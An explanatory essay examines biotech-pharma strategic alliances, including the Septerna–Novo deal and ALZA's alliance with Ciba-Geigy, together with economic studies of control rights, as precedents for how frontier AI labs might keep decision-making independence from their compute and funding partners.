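# Strategic alliances in biotechnology and other industries as precedents for AI lab independence

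## What an alliance is and how a funder can control a smaller firm

A strategic alliance is a long-term contract between two companies that work together but stay legally separate, usually to develop a technology that one of them has begun and cannot afford to finish. The larger company, or senior partner, supplies money, equipment or distribution. The smaller company, or junior partner, supplies the invention and most of the people who understand it. Biotechnology firms have signed such contracts with drug companies since the 1970s. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) reports that in the 1990s alliances overtook public share offerings as the industry's main source of finance. It estimates that biotech firms signed about 700 alliances in 2005, with promised payments of some $56 billion before any product went on sale.

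Young biotech firms form alliances with large drug companies mostly because of timing. A new drug needs years of laboratory work and then trials in patients before anyone buys it, and a young firm has no sales income in the meantime. Even if the drug works, the firm has no factory or sales force. A large drug company has both, along with the cash. In other industries the smaller firm may need network equipment or computing power instead, but the bargain is similar. *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, a 2022 chapter by Donald Drakeman, Lisa Drakeman and Nektarios Oraiopoulos in *The Business of Biotechnology*, describes the arrangement as a purchase on a pay-as-you-go instalment plan. Paying in instalments lets the large company inspect the work while it is under way and ask for changes.

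Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have a similar problem. Training takes enormous computing power, much of it in data centres that a few far larger companies own, and labs must pay for it before the revenue arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned to such companies for money and computing power. A lab can hold back a model it considers dangerous only if it still controls that decision when its partner would rather sell. The AI alliances are young, whereas many biotech alliances have already ended in a break-up or a takeover. The biotech contracts are also public, because a listed company in the United States must disclose deals that are material to its business. These filings come disproportionately from firms that did well enough to list their shares, as Lerner and Malmendier point out, so the weakest junior partners are probably under-represented.

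### The steps of a typical deal

A recent contract has the usual parts of an alliance. In May 2025 Septerna, a US biotech firm, and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk agreed to work together to find pills for metabolic diseases. Septerna set out the terms in *Collaboration and Research Service Agreements*, a note to the annual report it filed in March 2026.

The deal opened with an upfront payment of $195 million, which Novo cannot reclaim. *Anatomy of a Biotech Business Development Deal* (Conde and Pferdehirt, 2022), a guide by two investors for founders, describes such a payment as a fee for access to what the start-up has already built. Once the money has arrived, the senior partner can no longer threaten to withhold it. But the junior partner also grants its licences at this point, so it gains most by bargaining hard beforehand. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Protective Provisions in Biotech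 Strategic Alliances* recommends an auction, since rival bidders push up the price and make the larger company more willing to accept other terms.

Novo reimburses all of Septerna's research costs on four joint programmes. In an alliance, scientists from both sides normally write a work plan, which the lawyers attach to the contract. A funder can first gain control over decisions through the power to change that plan. Novo can change it within limits, and can also add programmes. Septerna's accounts assign $41.2 million of the upfront payment to the right to add programmes. That figure measures the discount Novo would get on the extra work, so it is not quite a price for control, but it is unusual to see any figure attached to such a clause.

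Milestone payments are due when the project reaches a stated goal, such as the choice of a drug candidate, the start of a clinical trial, an official approval or a level of sales. Septerna can earn up to about $498 million per programme, or nearly $2 billion if all four programmes hit every target. At the end of 2025 it counted none of these payments as probable. The larger shift of power also happens at this stage, because once the partners have selected a candidate, Novo takes over development and sale at its own expense, and Septerna's later income depends on how hard Novo tries. Contracts usually address this by requiring "commercially reasonable efforts" and, according to Morgan Lewis, only occasionally set timetables.

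If a product reaches the market, the junior partner receives royalties, a percentage of sales. Septerna would receive a mid to high single-digit percentage. For one product, Septerna can choose to share profits and losses instead. It must then repay the development costs Novo has reimbursed, at a multiple set in the contract, so a firm short of cash could hardly use this option.

Some senior partners also buy shares in the smaller firm. Conde and Pferdehirt note that the advertised upfront payment often includes equity, and that a stake can help the drug company if it later considers a merger. Septerna's account of its deal with Novo does not include a shareholding.

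During the work, a joint steering committee with members from both companies oversees it and decides by consensus. If the committee can't agree, biopharmaceutical contracts can give one partner authority over the disputed matter. Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid administrative interfaces*, found such clauses more often where a stalemate would be costly. A junior partner may therefore hold half the seats and still be overruled on important matters if the other partner has the final say.

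The last means of control is the right to terminate. Of the 580 biotech research contracts from 1980 to 2001 that Lerner and Malmendier examined, 97% contained some right to terminate. In 39%, the funder could terminate unconditionally. They include termination for breach in that share because the funder can act at once and leave the other side to prove in court that it was wrong. In 11% of all the contracts, the departing funder also obtained broad rights to the technology, which is called a reversion right.

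### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

Many clauses in an alliance contract concern decisions rather than payments because nobody can specify in advance what research will find. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), which explains the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of a researcher developing a new technology for a company. The two sides cannot specify the innovation beforehand, and a judge may be unable to tell afterwards how good it is. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves such matters open. It then matters who decides when something unforeseen happens. Under Hart's definition of ownership, the owner of an asset has this power by default, because an owner may use the asset in any way that no earlier contract, custom or law forbids. A control right, meaning a contractual right to take or block a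 particular decision, gives part of that power to someone who does not own the asset.

Funders have legitimate reasons to want such rights. In 37% of the contracts Lerner and Malmendier studied, the parties could not name a lead product when they signed. The typical research firm had also entered four other alliances in the previous three years, so a funder could reasonably fear that its money would pay for someone else's project. The threat to leave and keep the technology discourages the firm from diverting the money. Funders had both rights in 15% of the contracts without a clear lead product and 9% of the rest. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but most funders in both groups did not have both rights.

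Dependence also creates a problem economists call hold-up, in which one side commits itself to the relationship and the other uses that commitment to renegotiate the terms. A firm that expects this will invest less, even if it never happens.

The Academy shows the effect with a small model. A researcher needs a machine to produce something worth *b* to a partner. If the researcher owns the machine, the work could also earn a smaller amount, *v*, elsewhere. The two split the gain from working together evenly, so the researcher receives *v* + (*b* − *v*)/2. If the partner owns the machine, the researcher can earn nothing elsewhere and receives only *b*/2. For example, if *b* is $100 million and *v* is $40 million, the researcher gets $70 million as owner and $50 million otherwise.

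Ownership also affects investment. Suppose an improvement would cost the researcher $6 million and add $10 million to *b* and $6 million to *v*. A researcher who owned the machine would collect $8 million and make the improvement, but one who didn't would collect only $5 million and not make it, although it is worth more than it costs. If the improvement cost $9 million, even the owner would decline, so ownership reduces the problem without removing it. The model is very simple and assumes that the two sides always reach a deal, but it explains why being able to go elsewhere is valuable to a junior partner that never does.

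### Ownership, contract and dependence

A senior partner can gain control by owning enough shares to elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Robinson and Stuart (2007), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, read 125 contracts for early-stage research and found that equity stakes sometimes came with board seats and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. The rights varied with the size of the stake. A junior partner can limit this kind of control with a standstill, in which the investor promises that, for a set period, it will not raise its stake above a limit or bid for the company. Companies often put the standstill in a governance agreement, a contract with a large shareholder that also sets rules for board seats and voting.

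A senior partner can control a junior one through contract, without owning shares. Besides vetoes, these contracts often include option rights, exclusivity and rights of first refusal. An option right lets the senior partner license or take over a project later on terms agreed in advance. The senior partner can then pay less at the start and wait for evidence, but the junior partner can no longer offer the project to others. Exclusivity commits a firm to deal with only one partner for supply, licensing or distribution. It may cover a single disease or a whole technology, and the broader scope leaves the junior partner far less freedom. A right of first refusal obliges the junior partner to offer a deal to the senior partner before anyone else.

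This last right can discourage rival bidders even though it looks mild, because they have less reason to spend months on an offer if another company has first claim on the deal. *An Empirical Analysis of Strategic Contracts* (Guo, Hua and Jiang, 2013) found that drug companies used rights of this type more when other drug companies were more likely to enter. The pattern fits equally well with a wish to keep competitors out and a wish to protect money already spent, and the paper allows for both. Either way, the harm may appear years later. *Early Stage Life Sciences Partnerships Raise Later Stage Considerations* (2025), a note by the law firm Sidley, warns that restrictive terms can impair later fundraising, further alliances and the eventual sale of the company.

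A partner can control a smaller firm that depends on it even without a contractual right to do so, because it may only need to mention that it could delay the next payment or delivery. Septerna's 2025 accounts show that about $45 million of its $46 million in revenue came from Novo. But Novo had by then paid the $195 million and could not take it back, so Septerna is less exposed than the revenue figures suggest. A firm that relies on small, frequent payments is in a weaker position, and Morgan Lewis notes that larger companies usually prefer to pay as the technology develops. They do this to avoid paying for failures, but it also lets them press for changes at each instalment. *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (Merges and Lerner, 1997) found that junior partners in poor financial health also keep fewer control rights when they sign.

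These routes can give the funder agenda control, the power to decide what the junior partner researches, builds or drops, regardless of who owns its shares. A list of shareholders will not show whether the funder has this power. The contract alone will not show it either, because the funder may never use a veto it holds, or may have no veto but get its way by threatening to withhold money.

### Four tests of autonomy

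Autonomy here means that the junior partner still makes its own main decisions. This differs from commercial success and safe conduct, since a firm that makes every decision itself can still go bankrupt or act recklessly. A firm that gives up most of its decisions can still see its drug reach millions of patients, and a cautious senior partner may restrain it from reckless conduct. Four questions test only for autonomy, and the Septerna deal shows how to apply them.

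| Test | What to look at | Septerna and Novo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the projects? | The research plan, the final say on the committee, the power to stop work | Novo may change the joint plan and takes over after candidate selection; Septerna chooses its other projects |
| Who may use the technology? | Licences, exclusivity, reversion rights | Novo has exclusive licences for the agreed drug targets; Septerna keeps all other rights to its platform |
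| Who can veto other partners or funding? | Exclusivity, rights of first refusal, vetoes over new investors | The two work exclusively on the agreed targets; Septerna mentions no veto over its other deals |
| Can the junior partner leave or refuse a takeover? | Termination rights, shareholdings, any standstill, cash in the bank | Either side may terminate if the other commits a breach and fails to repair it; Septerna mentions no Novo shareholding |

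By these tests, Septerna has handed over much of the control of four programmes but kept control of the company. That could change even if the contract did not. If its own projects failed and its cash ran low, Septerna would still have the right to choose its research, but it might be able to afford only the work that Novo was willing to fund.

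## What studies of biotech contracts found about who gets control

Septerna's freedom to choose its other projects depends partly on having cash. Economists have tested whether the same is true of biotech firms in general by reading hundreds of alliance contracts, recording which rights the funder received, and comparing those rights with the biotech firms' finances. Most of this research starts from a model in *The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994).

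### The Aghion–Tirole model

In the model, a customer pays a research firm for research whose result it wants to use. The firm's effort raises the chance of success, but the contract is incomplete in that it cannot require that effort or a particular innovation. It can only settle who will own whatever the research produces, and the two sides bargain over the price once there is a result. As Robinson and Stuart summarise it, ownership should tend to go to the side whose contribution makes the most difference to the project. Whether that side gets ownership depends on who has cash.

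An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an innovation would be worth 100 to the funder, which has the factories and sales force to use it. The chance of success is 30% if the junior partner does only routine work and 50% if it makes a special effort, which costs it 8.

If the funder owns the result, it can use the innovation without paying more, so the junior partner has no reason to make the effort. If the junior partner owns it, the funder has to buy it, and they split the value, 50 each. The effort then raises the junior partner's expected income by 10, from 15 to 25, which is more than the 8 it costs.

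| Owner of the result | Special effort? | Chance of success | Funder expects | Junior partner expects, after costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | No | 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Junior partner | Yes | 50% | 25 | 17 | 42 |

Ownership by the junior partner creates 12 more in total but leaves the funder 5 worse off, so the funder will agree to it only for an upfront payment of at least 5. The junior partner would pay that if it could, since it gains from any price below 17. If it has no cash, the funder keeps ownership and the two partners give up the extra 12. Promising the funder a larger share of the proceeds doesn't help in this model, because the partners settle the price only after the innovation exists, and by then the junior partner would insist on half.

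The result also depends on how much the junior partner's work matters. If its effort raised the chance of success to 70%, the funder could expect 35 as a buyer, more than the 30 it gets as an owner, so it would give up ownership without asking for payment. A firm with no money can therefore keep control if its researchers can raise the chance of success enough (above 60% in this example). It can also keep control if several funders want the same project, since each must then accept 25 or get nothing.

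*The Management of Innovation: Experimental Evidence* (2017) reports a laboratory test of Aghion and Tirole's model with 576 participants. Ownership affected how much people invested and how they divided the revenue, much as Aghion and Tirole had predicted. But when the two sides communicated, customers were less reluctant to give up ownership to a research unit without money than the model implies. Drug companies and biotech firms negotiate at length before signing, so the model may well overstate how much a shortage of cash matters.

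### Counting rights in 200 contracts

If the model is right, biotech firms with more money should keep more control. Lerner and Merges tested this on 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995 in *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998), the journal version of their 1997 paper. In most, a drug company paid a biotech firm for research, and in some, another biotech firm paid.

They identified 25 rights that appeared in between 5% and 95% of the contracts, and counted how many each funder held. Some rights concern the work itself, such as managing clinical trials, manufacturing the drug or selling it. Others let the funder extend the alliance, end it without giving a reason, own the patents, delay scientific publications, sit on the junior partner's board or buy its shares.

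The companies seem to have negotiated most of these rights separately. Lerner and Merges checked all 300 possible pairs of rights and found only ten in which each right appeared in at least two-thirds of the contracts that included the other. Leaving out four overlapping rights hardly changed the results. If the rights had come in fixed packages, the count would mean little, because one decision could change the total by five or six.

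Funders got fewer rights from richer biotech firms. The correlation between the number of rights a funder got and the biotech firm's total assets was −0.21 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none). The correlations for the firm's cash and shareholders' equity were almost the same. Its profit had no significant correlation with the number of rights, which makes some sense because biotech firms with plenty of money often spend more on research and so report larger losses. Funders with more cash got more rights, but their overall size made no clear difference.

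The effect is reliable but small. In Lerner and Merges' regressions, an extra $100 million of assets (in 1995 dollars) was associated with about 0.8 fewer rights for the funder. If the firm had no equity capital and no relevant patents, the funder was predicted to get just under ten of the 25 rights. Few firms in the sample can have had close to $100 million, since one with $41 million was well above the average. Going from nothing to $41 million would have reduced the funder's count by about a third of one right. All the factors in these regressions together explained between 3% and 10% of the variation in the count, so most of the differences between contracts came from something else.

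Lerner and Merges nevertheless concluded that the junior firm's finances affect who gets control the most, more than any mutual concern to maximise the joint value of the project. Delerue and Lejeune (2013) quote the passage in *Joint Patenting in R&D Alliances*, a later study of biotech deals. The conclusion is a fair ranking of the factors Lerner and Merges measured, but it doesn't mean that money decides most of what is in a contract.

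The finding held up well when the researchers allowed for the year of signing, earlier contracts between the same two companies, earlier investments by the funder, and products such as diagnostic tests that cost less to get approved. It also held up when they allowed for alliances between companies of similar wealth, where neither side is clearly the senior partner. The estimated effect of $100 million in assets stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 of a right throughout.

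The model's predictions fit the evidence less well for project stage. The model predicts that the junior partner will keep more control over early-stage projects, because that is when the partners can specify least and the researchers' knowledge matters most. In the simple correlations, however, funders held more rights over early projects, possibly because those projects often belong to poorer firms. Lerner and Merges describe the evidence on stage as ambiguous, and it gives no real support to the idea that companies assign control to whoever can use it best.

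Lerner and Merges report that among firms with money, those with stronger patent positions bargained harder and kept more rights, as one would expect. But among firms with few resources, additional patents went with more rights for the funder. Lerner and Merges saw this as a reason to doubt that alliance contracts are designed to maximise joint value. Perhaps a poor firm with good patents has more that a funder wants and is no better able to refuse, but that is a guess.

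The supplementary tables show that, whichever other right a funder held, at least 86% of the contracts granting that right also let the funder shelve projects. At most 14% of them gave it control of the alliance's top committee. The right to shelve projects, which matters a great deal for control of the agenda, was therefore close to standard, and funders rarely needed a committee majority to get it. Poor and rich junior partners differed mainly in which other rights they gave up.

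The alliance chapter in *The Business of Biotechnology* goes further and states that the drug company normally keeps the vast majority of control rights. Lerner and Merges counted ten out of 25, which is not a vast majority, but their count understates funders' total rights because they left out any right that nearly every contract contained.

The theory of incomplete contracts seems to apply to more than drug development, with its long trials and approvals. Elfenbein and Lerner (2003), in *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999*, examined more than 100 alliances between early web portals and other firms, and found that the division of ownership and control fitted the theory.

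### Deals signed when share markets were weak

The state of the share market is a better measure of a biotech firm's bargaining power than the firm's bank balance, because the firm has little influence over whether investors favor biotech in a given year. Investors give more money to firms with better science, so if firms with less cash get worse contracts, the reason may be that their projects are worse.

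Biotech firms also rely on alliances most when they can raise little from investors. According to *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* (2005), these firms raised $6.2 billion from drug companies in 1998, three times what they raised from private and public share sales combined. Share prices were relatively low in 1994, 1995, 1997 and 1998, and in each of those years alliances brought in more than all other sources combined. Many firms thus negotiate with a drug company when they have the fewest alternatives.

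Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, again studied 200 biotech alliances from 1980 to 1995. Contracts signed when firms could raise little from share sales were more likely to give the larger company most of the control. These alliances were also significantly less successful than the rest, and the partners were disproportionately likely to renegotiate them if the market later improved.

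These findings fit the worked example. A firm that cannot sell shares cannot raise the 5 it needs to buy ownership, so the funder keeps ownership and the project suffers. Once investors return, the firm can raise the money and offer the funder between 5 and 17 for the rights, and both sides gain as long as there is still useful work to do. The renegotiations are probably the strongest evidence, because a funder that already has most of the control has no obvious reason to reopen the contract unless the firm can now offer it something.

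The success finding needs more care because it differs between the 2003 article and an earlier working paper with the same title. The working paper (Lerner and Tsai 2000) tied the poor results to deals that combined a weak market with control by the funder. The 2003 abstract ties them to weak-market deals as a group. Only the narrower finding points to control as the cause. If weak-market deals did badly regardless of who had control, a general shortage of money would explain the results just as well.

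Success was also rare overall. According to figures cited in a 2005 draft of Lerner and Malmendier's paper, 14% of the full set of 200 alliances had led to an approved product by December 1998. Among alliances that began at the discovery stage, 5% had done so and only 31% had reached clinical trials. The most recent deals were about three years old by then, so some successes were presumably still to come. But 14% of 200 is 28 alliances, so a comparison between good and bad periods has only 28 successes to split between the two groups.

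Lerner and Merges had found no significant link between market conditions and the total number of rights a funder received. But funders got fewer of the five rights over clinical trials, process development, manufacturing and marketing when biotech firms had raised more from share sales in the quarter before signing. So in a bad market, biotech firms may give up more of the rights over the main work without giving up more rights in total.

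Comparing good and bad years doesn't fully remove the problem of project quality either. In a bad year, firms with strong prospects may be able to wait, while desperate ones sign. The signed deals would then include more weak projects and fail more often even if control made no difference. But drug companies also have more sellers to choose from in a bad year and might pick better projects, which would raise success rates. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

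### Why funders want to leave with the technology

Reversion rights can stop a junior partner from diverting the funder's money. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, the junior partner may spend the money on other projects or on science that mainly builds its researchers' reputations, and the funder can see this but could not prove it in court. The contract also makes the funder pay something when it leaves, which gives it less reason to end a good project just to seize the technology.

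The conflict of interest behind this is real. Lerner and Malmendier compared the two sides' patents for 100 contracts chosen at random from their sample. The research firms' patents each cited about 27 non-patent sources, mostly scientific articles, while the funders' patents cited about 14. About three-quarters of the research firms' other recent alliances were in overlapping technology. One such conflict led to a 1993 lawsuit in which Alkermes, a biotech firm funding research at the smaller Cortex Pharmaceuticals, accused Cortex of working on a drug in a field where Alkermes had exclusive rights.

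After controlling for other differences, Lerner and Malmendier found that contracts that did not specify a lead product had roughly twice the odds of giving the funder both a free right to leave and broad rights to the technology. The pattern was just as strong after controlling for the identity of the most frequent funders, so it is not only the result of a few aggressive drug companies insisting on these terms everywhere. Termination rights alone showed no such pattern. Funders apparently combine the two terms for a particular purpose, and a junior partner that can define its project precisely has a good argument for refusing both terms together.

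Money seems to matter here too, though the evidence is weaker. The relationship was clear among research firms with below-median income, but about half as strong and not statistically significant among the others. The difference between the two groups was also not significant, so it could be due to chance.

Lerner and Malmendier also tested whether funders demand these terms from firms they think are bad at research. As a rough measure of quality, they used the reputation of the investment bank that took each firm public. If the clauses were meant to get rid of bad researchers, the relationship should have been stronger among firms with less reputable banks. It was stronger among firms with highly ranked banks, although again the difference was not significant. A funder would also have little reason to claim the technology of a firm it considered incompetent. This is decent evidence against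 the quality explanation for reversion rights, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for the other rights poor firms give up.

In the 2005 draft, the link between hard-to-specify research and these terms was strongest when the funder was itself a biotech company, which matters for a junior partner choosing a funder. Lerner and Malmendier argue that such a funder can profitably use the technology without the original researchers, so its threat to leave is more believable. A conventional drug company with no expertise in the field would lose more by leaving.

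### Small shareholdings and promises nobody can check

Shares play a fairly small part in these deals. The 2002 draft of Robinson and Stuart's paper covers 126 early-stage genomics contracts. In 81 of them, the funder bought shares in the junior partner. The average stake was worth roughly 5% of the firm, too little to elect a board. The possible payments under the average contract came to about half the firm's value, so a junior partner had far more to fear from losing the contract than from being outvoted.

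Even so, many of the contracts that gave the funder shares barred it from buying more on the open market, a form of standstill. Robinson and Stuart infer that a stake gives some control even without board seats or special voting rights. The firms may instead have seen little danger in the 5% stake itself and wanted to prevent it from becoming the first step of a takeover.

Funders took shares more often when the research was harder to define. Aghion and Tirole's model cannot explain this, because in it the partners can cancel out the effect of any shareholding by adjusting the licence fee. One possible explanation is that shares reassure a funder that it will profit if its money ends up helping the firm's other projects.

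Many of the contracts also contained promises that no one could easily verify. Some required the junior partner to spend a certain number of working hours on particular activities. Others required the drug company to pursue the alliance's drugs as vigorously as its own. People in the industry told Robinson and Stuart that no explicit mechanism existed to monitor compliance, which presumably rested on trust and the hope of future business. A junior partner that gives up development in return for a promise of effort may therefore never be able to show that the promise was broken.

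A funder can also use detailed terms on staff and spending to come close to running a research group while owning almost none of the firm that employs it. Robinson and Stuart observe that many projects looked as if the contract's drafters wanted them to resemble work inside the drug company.

### Which rights biotech firms want to keep

Lerner and Merges gave every right the same weight, so a firm that let its partner choose the research projects lost one point, the same as a firm that let its partner handle patent lawsuits. Weighting the rights is difficult for anyone studying signed contracts, because a contract records the terms the parties agreed to but not how much they cared about each one.

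In *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances*, Haeussler and Higgins (2012) surveyed biotech companies in several countries about which control rights they preferred. The answers fell into two groups, one concerning research and the other concerning later activities such as manufacturing and sales. Firms generally wanted the rights that matched their strengths. Those with more skill and experience in running alliances more strongly preferred the research rights.

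Haeussler and Higgins argue from this that more rights are not always better, because a firm with the right to decide also has to decide well. A firm of scientists may be wise to leave a patent lawsuit to a partner with a large legal department. On this view, the simple count exaggerates how much some junior partners lost. A firm that gave up every right over sales but still chose its own research could be more autonomous, in the sense that matters here, than one that gave up only the choice of projects.

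However, firms that planned to move into sales themselves wanted the sales rights in advance, before they had the skills to use them. Their reasons included learning from the partner and avoiding later dependence on a small number of drug companies. For such a firm, signing away rights it cannot yet use may turn out to be the most damaging concession. But the survey recorded firms' preferences, which do not prove that holding these rights would have helped them.

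### What the contracts leave out

Alliances often help junior partners a great deal. Powell, Koput and Smith-Doerr (1996), in *Interorganizational Collaboration and the Locus of Innovation*, found that biotech firms with better connections to other organisations grew faster. Lerner and Malmendier report that an alliance played a key role in eight of the ten leading biotech drugs of 2005, with combined sales of $23.3 billion that year. Some of these drugs might never have reached patients if their inventors had insisted on keeping control of every decision.

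Connections may be partly a result of growth, since successful firms attract partners. And a firm can grow quickly while someone else picks its projects. But having several partners probably also helps a firm keep its autonomy. In the hold-up model, a firm's share depends on what it could earn elsewhere, and a firm with four funders can refuse one of them more easily than a firm with only one.

The evidence is also old, with the main contract samples ending between 1995 and 2001. The $195 million that Novo paid Septerna upfront is several times the total assets of a typical firm in Lerner and Merges' sample, even after adjusting for inflation. It would therefore be unwise to apply their figure of 0.8 of a right per $100 million to a company today, though the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

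The largest gap in this evidence is that a contract records only what the partners agreed to when they signed. The initial division of control does have later effects. In a sample of 116 biotech alliances, Delerue and Lejeune found that it influenced whether the partners went on to hold patents jointly. But none of the counts measure how often a funder shelved a project or overruled the researchers, or how often it got its way without any right to do so. A funder may also fail to get its way despite having the right to. Lerner and Merges describe how the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy obtained almost total control of its junior partner ALZA on paper, but ALZA's researchers still found ways around its instructions.

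## ALZA and Ciba-Geigy, with two contrasting biotech deals

ALZA was a Californian company that looked for better ways to deliver existing drugs, such as skin patches and slow-release tablets. Its first two products, an eye insert for glaucoma and a contraceptive, solved hard technical problems but sold badly. *Alza Breaks out of the Ivory Tower* (Longman, 1996) reports that by the late 1970s ALZA could no longer afford its infrastructure and was looking for a buyer. It found Ciba-Geigy, and the two companies signed a deal in January 1978.

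Lerner and Merges studied the deal using internal documents and interviews with managers. When ALZA signed, it had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned, so its cash would have lasted about two weeks. It had nearly used up its bank credit and had broken several loan covenants, the conditions a lender sets on a borrower's finances. It couldn't sell shares to the public either, because the market was weak and investors thought its earlier statements had been too optimistic.

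### What Ciba-Geigy received

ALZA gave up control on all four tests of autonomy.

| What Ciba-Geigy received | Test it decided | Consequence for ALZA |
|---|---|---|
| A super-majority on the joint board that approved research projects | Who chooses the projects? | Ciba-Geigy could outvote it on any project |
| The right to license and manufacture any current or future product | Who may use the technology? | It could not keep a product from Ciba-Geigy |
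| The power to block any other alliance | Who can veto other partners or funding? | It needed permission to work for anyone else |
| Eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's own board | Mainly who chooses the projects, and whether ALZA can leave | Ciba-Geigy's side could outvote everyone else on company decisions |
| 80% of the votes, through a new class of preferred shares | Can the junior partner leave or refuse a takeover? | It could not leave without Ciba-Geigy's consent |

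Ciba-Geigy could convert its preferred shares into ordinary ones, which would have given it 53% of ALZA's equity. Until then it had 80% of the votes, which Lerner and Merges explain let it use ALZA's losses to reduce its own taxes. The extra votes probably added little control, since 53% is already a majority. Several other terms also overlapped. For example, Ciba-Geigy controlled the board, so it hardly needed a separate veto over alliances, although the veto would have remained if it had later sold some of its shares.

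### Why the control worked badly

Ciba-Geigy could approve or reject every project, but it relied on ALZA's researchers to do the work. Disputes were frequent, and Lerner and Merges report that researchers sometimes ignored instructions. According to the teaching slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Technology Strategy* (2008), ALZA staff who wanted quick decisions avoided the liaison desks the companies had set up to handle communication, and many people at Ciba-Geigy believed that ALZA had caused the resulting misunderstandings on purpose.

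Ciba-Geigy also tried closer supervision. From 1979 the joint research board had to authorise any departure of more than 10% from a project's budget, and it took underspending as a sign of weak commitment. ALZA's project leaders had to file quarterly reports on progress against milestones. Ciba-Geigy doesn't seem to have learned much more about the work as a result. By 1981 both companies were writing progress reports that disclosed as little as they could. ALZA wanted to know how Ciba-Geigy's trials were going, but Ciba-Geigy feared that ALZA would use the information to help its competitors.

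Some of the resistance came from inside Ciba-Geigy. In 1981 two skin patches, one with nitroglycerin for angina and one with the hormone estradiol, were ready for final testing. The two Ciba-Geigy scientists who sponsored the projects refused to pass them to the company's own testing departments and ran the tests with ALZA's staff instead. Both were senior enough to ignore the complaints. ALZA's researchers thus had allies with authority in the parent company, so it would be misleading to describe this as a small firm's staff outwitting a large one. The nitroglycerin patch later became the first ALZA product to reach $100 million in sales by licensees.

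Resistance also had limits, because Ciba-Geigy could evidently slow a project down more easily than it could make researchers carry one out as instructed. In 1981, ALZA's other main technology, a slow-release tablet called OROS, had no projects in clinical trials. All the OROS projects went through Ciba-Geigy's normal channels and competed with drugs it already sold. Ciba-Geigy may have let them languish for that reason. But it had also found that OROS was not ready for use with a wide range of drugs, so the delay may have been technical. After the split, Pfizer used OROS in Procardia XL, a heart drug that reached $1 billion in annual sales in 1992.

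Ciba-Geigy's ownership did the most damage to ALZA's business with other companies. Ciba-Geigy eventually approved about 75% of ALZA's proposals for outside contracts, but only after long delays. Its reviewers found the proposals too vague, and ALZA replied that more detail would reveal information about Ciba-Geigy's competitors. Longman writes that even with permission, ALZA could not find enough clients, because other drug companies didn't want to share sensitive information with a firm that Ciba-Geigy owned. These contracts brought in only $3 million in 1981. A senior partner's shareholding can therefore keep other partners away even when it uses its veto sparingly.

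### The separation and what ALZA did next

In November 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back to ALZA. Lerner and Merges attribute this to frustration with the disputes, but MIT OpenCourseWare's figures suggest money mattered as well. ALZA's sales from 1978 to 1980 were $8 million, against a projected $43 million. It was losing $5 million to $6 million a year and needed another $6 million to $10 million over the next three years, so Ciba-Geigy would have had to pay more to stay. Ciba-Geigy's scientists also believed they now knew as much as ALZA about testing and developing drugs in ALZA's delivery systems, and more about large-scale production.

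Outside investors were potentially interested in ALZA, but they needed its position with Ciba-Geigy clarified first. ALZA paid for the shares mostly by giving up future income. It accepted lower royalties on a few products and gave Ciba-Geigy a royalty-free licence to everything else it had developed for its former parent. A junior partner without cash can buy its independence if it has products the senior partner still wants, but it will be poorer afterwards.

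ALZA was nearly bankrupt when the companies separated in 1982, according to *ALZA Corporation* (2001), an entry in the *International Directory of Company Histories*. To pay for research, it signed contracts that December with a partnership of outside investors, who would fund new patches and give ALZA an option to license them (ALZA, 1982). The attached licence form barred ALZA from passing the rights on to Ciba-Geigy. ALZA made its first annual profit in 1983, and its revenue grew to $71 million in 1987 and $250 million in 1992. In 2001 it agreed to a takeover worth about $10.5 billion (*Johnson & Johnson to Merge with ALZA Corporation*, 2001).

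ALZA no longer had a controlling shareholder, but for years its clients made the main decisions about its products. They chose the drugs, ran the clinical trials and decided when to launch, while ALZA usually received 5% to 10% of sales. By the mid-1990s an estimated 45% of its royalties came from Procardia XL, but the drug's seller, Pfizer, was trying to move patients to a newer drug of its own. Another client, Sandoz, had still not launched a tablet that US regulators had approved in 1994. In 1991 ALZA had tried to get a partner, Wyeth-Ayerst, to fund a broad programme that would include improved versions of generic drugs. Wyeth's researchers preferred to work on Wyeth's own drugs, and by late 1995 the two companies had cancelled everything in the programme. In 1993 ALZA put $250 million of its own cash into a separate company to fund projects that ALZA proposed, and ALZA would have the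 right to sell the resulting products.

### ImmuLogic raises money first

ImmuLogic, a Massachusetts biotech firm developing allergy treatments, was in a weak financial position in March 1991, though not nearly as weak as ALZA's had been. It was considering an alliance or a public share offering. Its managers feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until the firm had almost run out of cash, then demand concessions. They decided to sell shares first, in May, and look for a partner afterwards.

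Late that year ImmuLogic announced an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow, a US drug company that sold a leading antihistamine. Bernstein reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld that the payments could exceed $60 million. Marion Merrell Dow would buy a million shares, about a tenth of the enlarged company, for $18 million. ImmuLogic would develop and manufacture the products in the United States, market them there jointly with Marion Merrell Dow, and keep 50.1% of the US profits. Marion Merrell Dow would run development and marketing abroad and keep 55.1% of the profits there. A committee with equal numbers from each company would oversee the work.

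ImmuLogic's equal role in planning US marketing was an unusual right for a firm with no experience of selling drugs. ImmuLogic publicised the rights it had kept, and Repligen, another biotech firm, did the same after a deal the next year. Lerner and Merges found that analysts and the trade press responded well to both deals. Good terms may therefore make it easier to raise money later, although investors may just have liked the payments.

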